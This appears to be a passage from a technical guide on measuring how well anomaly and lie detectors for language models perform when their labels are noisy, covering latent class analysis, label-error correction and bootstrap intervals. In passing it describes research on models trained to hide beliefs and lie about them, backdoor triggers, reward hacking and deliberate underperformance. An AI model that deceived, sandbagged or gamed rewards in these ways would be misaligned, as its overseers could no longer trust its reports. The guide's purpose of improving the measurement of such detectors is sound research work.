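High agreement is also easy to reach when anomalies are rare. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) discusses three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Every pair agreed on at least 93% of the men, but Walter and Irwig estimate that each radiologist missed 24% to 36% of the true cases. Only about 5% of the men had the condition, so most of the agreement was about healthy men.

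Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between labellers that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, still depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of anomalies and mislabel 5% of normal inputs, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.72 if half of the inputs are anomalous, 0.41 if 5% are, and 0.13 if 1% are, although their error rates are the same in all three cases.

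Judges on a panel can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), five language models judged whether other models had lied. On transcripts involving games, each judge matched the panel's majority at least 95% of the time, but the majority matched a human annotator on only 6 of 10 transcripts. Ten is a small sample and the human may have been wrong on some of them, but the judges' agreement doesn't establish that their labels are correct.

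### Estimating error rates without certain labels

Agreement between labelling methods becomes more useful when an evaluator has enough methods and can assume that their errors are independent. The evaluator can then use latent class analysis, which treats the true label as an unknown ("latent") class and estimates the error rates of all the methods at once. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979, using the example of five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

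The simplest case has three methods, each of which mislabels anomalous and normal inputs equally often. The agreement formula rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

There is one such equation for each pair of methods, so three equations contain three unknown error rates. If A₁₂ is the agreement between methods 1 and 2, and so on, then

**1 − 2e₁ = √[(2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2A₂₃ − 1)]**

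Suppose methods 1 and 2 agree on 86% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. The formula gives √(0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48) = 0.9, so e₁ is 5%. The matching formulas give 10% for method 2 and 20% for method 3, and none of these estimates requires true labels.

A method usually has different flip rates for anomalous and normal inputs, and the share of anomalies is also unknown. Whether the data can determine all these numbers depends partly on how many unknowns there are and how many independent observations the data provide. Each method adds two unknown flip rates, and each population adds one unknown share of anomalies. Two methods can label an input in four ways, and since the four proportions add up to 1, they provide three independent observations, while three methods provide seven.

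| Methods | Populations | Unknowns | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Agreement between two labelling methods in one population is not enough to estimate their error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that adding a second population makes this possible if the share of positives differs between the two populations and each method has the same flip rates in both. If the shares are equal, the second population doesn't help.

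They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and Tine tests, using data from an American school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of people in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to these estimates.

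The requirement of equal flip rates is easy to violate. Hui and Walter suggest age groups as possible populations, but Walter and Irwig point out that breast tissue changes with age, so the error rates of breast cancer screening may change too. An evaluator of anomaly detectors could use a backdoored model at two stages of training as the two populations. The trigger worked on 48% of Keenan and colleagues' tagged Llama prompts early on and 99% later, so the shares of anomalies differ greatly. But a half-learned backdoor may be harder to recognise, which would change the flip rates.

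Every solution also has a second version, with "anomalous" and "normal" swapped throughout, whose error rates fit the data just as well. Hui and Walter choose between the two by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

With three or more methods, the usual way to calculate the estimates is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at each input's true label, such as the majority vote, and estimates the flip rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to calculate a probability that each input is anomalous, re-estimates the rates from the probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. These probabilities can serve as probabilistic labels. If the three methods above are wrong 5%, 10% and 20% of the time and half of all inputs are anomalous, an input that only the first method calls anomalous gets a probability of 0.35.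 Counting votes would give 0.33 whichever method cast the lone vote, but if it came from the least accurate method, the correct probability would be about 0.02.

### When the methods share errors

All of these estimates assume conditional independence, meaning that among inputs of the same true class, an error by one method makes an error by another no more or less likely. Hui and Walter consider this assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests, for which the assumption is less obviously reasonable.

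When the assumption fails, the analysis can rank the methods backwards. Suppose two methods both label inputs by the persona's name and are wrong on the same 20% of inputs, while a third is wrong on 10%, independently of them. The first two agree on every input, and each agrees with the third on 74%. The formula then gives error rates of 0% for the two worse methods and 26% for the best one, because it in effect treats the name-based labels as true and counts the third method's disagreements with them as errors.

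The radiologists may be a real case of correlated errors. Walter and Irwig's analysis makes the second radiologist look the least accurate, with more false positives and more missed cases than the other two. They note that this radiologist might be less accurate or use different criteria, but that the results also fit correlated errors between the other two. With three methods and one population, fitting the model uses all seven observations, so none are left to test these explanations.

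A fourth method leaves six spare observations, which the evaluator can use to test how well the model fits. But a poor fit doesn't by itself identify which methods share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding this in advance, if possible, from knowledge of how the tests work. It warns that ignoring shared errors can bias estimates of accuracy and prevalence. It also warns that all tests may become more sensitive as a disease becomes more severe. Similarly, unrelated labelling methods could fail together on subtle anomalies.

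Adding the shared errors to the model requires more data. With three methods, letting two of them share errors adds one unknown for each true class, which makes nine unknowns for seven observations. The data then no longer have a unique solution, as *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes.

Having more observations than unknowns may not be enough to determine the error rates. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of them measure the same biological process, so the analysis allowed their errors to be correlated, and it did the same for the other two. That makes 13 unknowns for 15 observations, but two pairs of dependent tests behave like two tests with four possible results each, so in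 a single population many sets of error rates would fit equally well. A Bayesian model can still produce estimates by adding prior assumptions about the rates, but the estimates then depend partly on those assumptions.

An evaluator with two judges and two name-based methods would have the same problem. Adding a third kind of evidence would help more than adding another judge or name-based method. Auditing a modest number of inputs would also help more, because it gives some of the error rates directly.

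### Labels for lies and deception

Evaluators score both anomaly detectors and lie detectors against labels that describe something inside the model. The problems with such labels are best documented in research on lie detectors, where the labels describe what the model believes or intends.

Similar problems affect studies of human lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of programs that judge people's statements, found that about 26% of reports inferred who was lying from criteria that were only plausible or were unreliable. It also estimated that reported accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with labels nobody could verify than with clear, verifiable ones. This may be because experiments that assign people to lie or tell the truth separate the two groups more cleanly.

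Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. The loan-summary model, which may have been planning or following a reflex, is one of their doubtful cases. Role-play produces others. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asked the agent about a possible breach. The model gave a false answer but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing fiction.

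In another test, Gemma 3 had to answer a question about viruses with a single letter, and according to the prompt, the right letter would help the user build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Labelling based on the wrong answer would classify this as deception, but the explanation makes an intent to deceive the user unlikely.

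One reply to Smith and colleagues is to study lies instead of strategic deception. On this view, a model lies if it says something it believes to be false, whatever its purpose. For many factual claims, an evaluator can find out what a model believes by asking it in several neutral ways. Smith and colleagues considered this approach valuable but incomplete, because a prompt may change what the model believes, and a model that has learned to recite a falsehood may have no contrary belief.

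Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to meet this objection by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. Some of these models, for example, assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also gave the models tasks that would reveal it indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 used the trained gender in 78% of these cases, and those built on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. The tasks and the written reasoning can mislead for different reasons, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

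Even so, Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a belief is itself a form of lie detection. A lie can enter a test set only if some method has already caught it, and they caught the lies in their set by reading the reasoning. A judge that read the same reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, while the other three detectors had medians between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the judge's lead to how they selected the examples.

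Other researchers don't base their labels on intent. *AgentDecept* (2026) labels an AI agent's report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. It also keeps undecided cases separate from honest ones. *DecepEval* (2026) has a judge record misleading behaviour, evidence of strategy and ordinary error in separate fields, so that a bug doesn't count as a lie. These labels are easier to check, but a good score against them is only indirect evidence that a detector would catch a model with a hidden plan.

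Hopkins and colleagues' dataset shows how unstable lie labels can be. Working with Anthropic, they collected about 200,000 examples by asking models questions neutrally, then again under pressure. The first labels came from signals such as a changed answer. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. For "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently if the message appears to be its own, 46% changed.

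These figures are not error rates, because the second label could be the wrong one. But if two sets of labels differ on 25% of examples, at least one set must be wrong on 12.5% or more. Some of the early errors came from answers that had changed at random, the same problem as in the experiments with hints. Hopkins and colleagues found that GPT-5's labels often matched their own better, but they find even their best labels hard to trust.

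Cooney and colleagues checked a different dataset and found more errors among the lies than among the honest answers. The dataset labels a wrong answer to a dangerous question as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems harmless. Another model, used to check the answer key, disagreed with it for 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If every disagreement meant a wrong label and the errors were independent of the detector's score, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of about 0.77.

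Asking the model about itself is no more reliable. Cooney and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to have a hidden goal. It falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives, 3 of 11 about deliberate underperformance, and 17.5% to 20% of questions about each of four other behaviours. Two Qwen models falsely confessed on at most 2.5% of questions about those four behaviours, so the rate of false confessions depends on the model.

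Llama's answer also depended on the wording. It said yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked about a "secret objective". A version that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system gave the same two answers, so neither question distinguished the two models. If a model falsely confesses in 20% of normal cases and 5% of cases are anomalous, about 80% of its confessions will be false, even if it confesses in every anomalous case.

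### Methods that measure different things

Two labelling methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. For example, when the string appears in front of 78 + 92, an output check gives a normal label and a counterfactual test may give an anomalous one. Improving the methods won't remove this kind of disagreement.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice between two such labels can completely change a result. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recover the bit from conversations with allies. The true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same there, so the probe could have learned to track either. They are always opposite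 in conversations with rivals.

For a Gemma model that had learned to lie to rivals every time, the probe's AUROC on rival conversations was 0.006 against the true bit and therefore 0.994 against the prescribed answer. The two values must add up to 1 because swapping the labels reverses every pairwise comparison, so their average is 0.5, the same as guessing. A reader who saw only the first value might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, while the second alone would make the probe look nearly perfect.

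A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. This probe had more training examples, including labelled rival conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may simply have read a stored copy of it.

An evaluator also cannot assume that a probe trained on allies always tracks the prescribed answer. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on allies for those models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth. An evaluator could not have seen this difference in the conversations with allies. To find out what a detector measures, an evaluator needs inputs on which the candidate labels differ.

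Labels for deception may not match labels for anomalous mechanisms. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that calling a model deceptive describes its beliefs and aims, which may not map neatly onto the mechanisms that compute its output. Its example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. We can say the program knows that one move is better than another, but no single part of the search contains that knowledge. A model might likewise deceive someone using the same mechanisms it uses for everything else, in which case even a perfect anomaly detector would miss all of its lies.

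An evaluator can tell labelling errors from differences in what the methods measure by sampling disagreements and asking what a flawless version of each method would have recorded. If the flawless versions would agree, the methods measure the same thing and at least one of the labels is a mistake. Otherwise, the methods measure different things.

Averaging makes sense only for labelling methods that measure the same thing. Ielanskyi and colleagues score each uncertainty method against several language-model judges separately and then average the AUROCs. With one judge, the AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Using four judges roughly halves this random variation but doesn't remove a bias that all four share. Latent class analysis also requires labelling methods that measure the same thing, because it assumes a single true label behind all of them.

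When labelling methods measure different things, the evaluator should report a separate score against each and say what each method measures. Jayabahu's probe, for example, scores 0.006 against the true bit and 0.994 against the prescribed answer.

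## Reporting a result with its label uncertainty

Readers should be able to see how much of a published score depends on the labels. The made-up evaluation below starts with recorded labels and ends with a published interval.

A test set has 200 recorded anomalies and 1,000 recorded-normal inputs, and a detector's measured AUROC on it is 0.86. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 120 of the recorded anomalies (60%) and 10 of the recorded-normal inputs (1%). To estimate the label errors, the evaluator audits a second batch from the same source, labelled the same way. In the audit, 20 of 100 recorded anomalies turn out to be normal and 2 of 200 recorded-normal inputs turn out to be anomalous, so α is 0.20 and β is 0.01. The evaluator can reuse this audit for later test sets.

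### From measured to corrected values

If the label errors are score-independent, the correction formulas give:

| | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.25% |

The AUROC ceiling is 1 − 0.21/2 = 0.895, so even a perfect detector would beat this one by only 0.035 on these labels.

About 160 of the 200 recorded anomalies are real, and the detector flags 120 of them, so its corrected detection rate is 75%. About 10 of the 1,000 recorded-normal inputs are hidden anomalies. The detector should flag 75% of those too, so seven or eight of its ten apparent false alarms are probably correct detections. The corrected false alarm rate is therefore two or three in 990 normal inputs.

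The audit gives a much better estimate of the detection rate than of the false-alarm rate. Its 95% interval for α is 12.7% to 29.2%, which gives detection rates from 69% to 85%. Its interval for β is 0.12% to 3.6%. The lower end gives a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, and any β above 1.3% gives a negative rate. The evaluator can therefore say that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is 0.25%.

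Rechecking the ten flagged inputs that were recorded as normal would answer most of this question with very little work. It would not improve the estimate of the detection rate, because the flagged inputs don't include the anomalies that the detector missed.

### An interval that includes the audit

The corrected AUROC is uncertain because both the test set and the audit are samples. The bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by redrawing from the existing ones, can account for both:

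1. Draw 200 recorded anomalies and 1,000 recorded-normal inputs from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the measured AUROC.
2. Draw 100 and 200 results from the two parts of the audit in the same way, and recalculate α and β.
3. Put the three numbers into the correction formula.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the corrected values.

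*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses this procedure to estimate a model's accuracy when another language model grades its answers. A small set of human grades serves as the audit.

If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the interval in the example is about 0.90 to 1.02. Skipping step 2 would treat α and β as exactly known and give an interval of about 0.91 to 1.00, which is a third narrower.

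The test set and the audit contribute about equally to the uncertainty. The measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.017, nearly all of it from the 200 recorded anomalies, so adding recorded-normal inputs would hardly reduce it. Auditing 400 recorded anomalies instead of 100 would narrow the interval by about a fifth.

Auditing inputs from the test set itself would narrow the interval more, to about 0.91 to 1.00 with the same number of audited inputs. The evaluator would keep each audit result attached to its input when redrawing, so a round that happens to include many mislabelled normal inputs would have a lower measured AUROC but also a higher α. These two changes partly cancel in the formula.

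The bootstrap fails when an audit finds no errors, because every redrawn audit also has none and β appears to be exactly zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calculates its interval from a formula and adds one imaginary correct judgement and one imaginary error to each part of the audit. The same adjustment would turn 0 errors in 200 into 1 in 202, so the number of errors would vary between redrawn audits.

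### Corrected values above 1

Roughly one bootstrap round in ten gives a corrected AUROC above 1, which is impossible. The audit's interval for α also includes values that produce this result. With α at 0.29 and β at 0.01, the corrected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.36/0.70, or 1.01.

This value doesn't mean the detector is perfect. At those error rates the ceiling is 0.85, and the measured AUROC of 0.86 exceeds it by less than one standard error, which chance or a slightly lower α could easily explain. If the errors are independent of the score, the measured AUROC also makes the top of the audit's interval for α less plausible.

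A larger audit could change this conclusion. If it put α firmly at 0.40, the ceiling would be 0.795, and the measured AUROC would exceed it by almost four standard errors. Chance would no longer be a good explanation, and the evaluator should suspect that the label errors are related to the score.

The audit already provides a direct check on whether label errors are independent of the detector's score. If they are, the detector should flag about 0.25% of the 20 normal inputs wrongly recorded as anomalous, so probably none. If it flags five, the correction formula doesn't apply, even though the corrected AUROC of 0.96 looks reasonable.

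Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1. This never excludes the true value, but it can hide a warning, because a reader who sees "0.90 to 1.00" can't tell whether the calculated upper limit was 1 or well above it. It is better to print 0.90 to 1.02 and add that the true AUROC can't exceed 1. Cutting off each bootstrap value before averaging would be worse, because it lowers the average.

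### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the audit only to count label errors. If the evaluator also runs the detector on the audited inputs, they can compute an AUROC directly from the audited labels. Prediction-powered inference combines a small, carefully labelled sample like this one with a large sample that has noisier labels. The evaluator scores the detector on the small sample twice, once with each kind of label. The difference between the two scores estimates the error from the noisier labels, and the evaluator uses it to adjust the result from the large sample.

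Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, gives a version that accepts any standard estimate. With AUROC it becomes

**estimate = careful AUROC on the audit + λ × (recorded AUROC on the test set − recorded AUROC on the audit)**

Suppose the detector's AUROC on the audited inputs is 0.95 with careful labels and 0.85 with recorded labels. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.95 + (0.86 − 0.85) = 0.96.

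The weight λ controls how much the recorded labels count. At 0, the estimate uses only the audited labels. Zrnic chooses the value that makes the estimate vary least across a first set of bootstrap rounds. The audit in the example over-represents recorded anomalies. To match the test set, each audited recorded anomaly should count as two inputs and each audited recorded-normal input as five.

For averages, such as the share of answers that are correct, this method beats the correction formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even with λ = 1 it has lower variance than the formula in large samples, unless the judge's labels are perfect. They assume that the audited cases are a random sample. In a test on human votes between pairs of chatbots, they used 10% of the votes as careful labels and a language model's choices as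 noisy ones. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with a tuned λ, 0.35 to 0.44 with λ = 1, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the correction formula. The formula's intervals cover most of the possible range because it divides by a small number when the judge is poor.

AUROC is more complicated. The next table gives its approximate 95% margins of error for the example's test set and audit, assuming that scores have bell-shaped distributions and that label errors don't depend on the score. The last column applies the same label errors to a much weaker detector.

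| Estimate | True AUROC 0.96 | True AUROC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±0.06 | ±0.06 |
| Careful labels only (λ = 0) | ±0.02 | ±0.07 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±0.06 | ±0.06 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned λ | ±0.02 | ±0.05 |

For the strong detector, 300 careful labels alone give a far more precise answer than the correction formula does with the whole test set. Nearly all real anomalies outscore nearly all normal inputs, and a small sample is enough to measure this well. The correction formula is less precise because an error in α scales the detector's whole advantage over guessing. The tuned λ is only about 0.12, and the cheap labels add almost nothing. For the weak detector, the scores of anomalies and normal inputs overlap so much that a small sample gives a noisy estimate, so the 1,200 cheap labels are worth using.

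Lee and colleagues found something similar for averages. With unlimited labels from a judge and the correction formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be right at least 85% of the time to beat careful labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although a judge on another benchmark was.

Tuning λ may not help when the audit is small, because the evaluator also has to estimate λ. For means of normally distributed data, *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the tuned method beats using n careful labels alone only if the correlation between cheap and careful labels is at least 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is about 0.10 for 100 careful labels and 0.35 for 10.

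Prediction-powered inference also doesn't require label errors to be independent of the detector's scores. If a judge misses the same subtle anomalies as the detector, a random audit will include some of them, correctly labeled. With only two hidden anomalies in the audit, though, the estimate could depend heavily on the detector's scores for those two.

The correction formula needs only α and β, so a reader can apply it to a published AUROC without access to the detector. For averages, it can also use an audit whose class mix differs from that of the evaluation data. Lee and colleagues show that it then stays unbiased if the judge's flip rates stay the same, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. For AUROC, the evaluator would have to estimate the flip rates from the audit and convert them to α and β for the evaluation data's class mix.

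### Has prediction-powered inference been extended to AUROC?

Most of the theory exists, but direct tests on AUROC are scarce. Zrnic's method applies to AUROC in principle, but the paper's examples are quantities such as averages, medians and correlations. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend the approach to U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger groups of observations, and give AUROC as an example. Their experiments cover income inequality, a test for changes in blood measurements and a measure of rank agreement, but not AUROC.

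When the true labels are unknown, the number of anomalous–normal pairs is also unknown, so AUROC has to be estimated as a ratio of two averages over pairs. Its confidence interval must account for error in both averages. The bootstrap does this automatically because it recalculates the whole ratio in each round.

Wang and colleagues also favour inputs where a wrong cheap label would probably change the result most when choosing which ones get careful labels, then weight each chosen input by the inverse of its chance of selection. This needed about 60% fewer careful labels than random sampling without predictions on the income data, and about 20% fewer on the other two datasets. An evaluator could similarly audit more of the doubtful inputs, as long as every input has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

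Medical statisticians have worked on a closely related problem for longer. *ssROC* (2023) evaluates programs that identify patients with a condition from their health records, when experts have reviewed only a few of the records. It uses the reviewed records to estimate the probability of the condition at each score, then uses these probabilities as labels for the rest. *ssROC* doesn't use a second set of noisy labels, but an evaluator could estimate the probability from the detector's score and the recorded label together. *Nonparametric Estimation of ROC Surfaces Under Verification Bias* (2016) mentions a 2006 method for estimating AUROC when only some patients get a definitive test.

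### Comparing two detectors

To compare two detectors, an evaluator should run both on the same inputs and bootstrap the difference in AUROC. Each round draws one set of inputs, scores both detectors on it and subtracts one AUROC from the other. An unusually hard draw lowers both AUROCs, so much of the sampling error cancels. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.017 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.7, the difference has a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.024 if the detectors were run on separate test sets.

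If the label errors are unrelated to either detector's scores, the evaluator doesn't need precise values of α and β to decide which detector is better. Dividing the difference by 1 − α − β divides its standard error by the same number, so the correction doesn't change the strength of the evidence for a difference. An uncertain α affects only the estimated size of the difference. The audit can check this assumption too. If one detector ranks the mislabelled normal inputs clearly higher than the other does, some of its lead comes from the wrong labels.

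The shrunken gap does raise the number of inputs needed. Suppose α + β is 0.5 and the true AUROCs differ by 0.04, so the expected measured gap is 0.02. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the standard error must be no more than the gap divided by 2.8, which is 0.014 for a gap of 0.04 and 0.007 for a gap of 0.02. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. An evaluator who would need 1,200 inputs with perfect labels therefore needs about 4,800 with the noisy labels.

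The real number may be higher. Two good detectors rank most anomalies near the top, so their ranks for a given anomaly differ little. Mislabelled normal inputs can appear anywhere in either ranking, which makes the measured difference noisier.

The extra inputs also have to include anomalies. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) bounds the chance that a rank-based method can tell two samples apart. The bound depends on the squared gap between AUROC and 0.5, multiplied by an effective sample size of mn/(m + n), where m and n are the sizes of the two samples. For 200 anomalies and 1,000 normal inputs, the effective sample size is 167. Adding only normal inputs could never raise it above 200, whereas 800 anomalies and 4,000 normal inputs would raise it to 667.

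Improving the labels can take fewer resources than adding inputs. Cutting α + β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the expected gap from 0.02 to 0.03 and reduces the number of inputs the evaluator needs from four times to about 1.8 times the number needed with perfect labels.

Using one pair of error rates for both detectors is reasonable only if they share a test set. If they monitor different models, each test set needs its own audit. Fiedler gives an example from a comparison of two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with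 separate careful labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to recompute the result:

- **Test set:** the number of inputs in each recorded group, how they were labelled, and which inputs the evaluator left out and why.
- **Scores:** a file with each input's recorded label and its score from every detector.
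- **Measured results:** AUROC, detection rate and false-alarm rate before any correction, and how the evaluator set the threshold.
- **Audit:** how the evaluator chose and relabelled the inputs, whether they came from the test set, and how many in each recorded group were right, wrong or undecided. The file should also give each audited input's careful label and detector scores.
- **Correction:** α, β, the ceiling, the method used and the corrected values, including any that are impossible.
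- **Interval:** what the evaluator redrew in each bootstrap round, whether audit results stayed attached to their inputs, and the number of rounds.
- **Score-independence check:** how the mislabelled inputs scored compared with correctly labelled inputs of the same true class.
- **Comparisons:** the difference between detectors on the same inputs, with its own interval.
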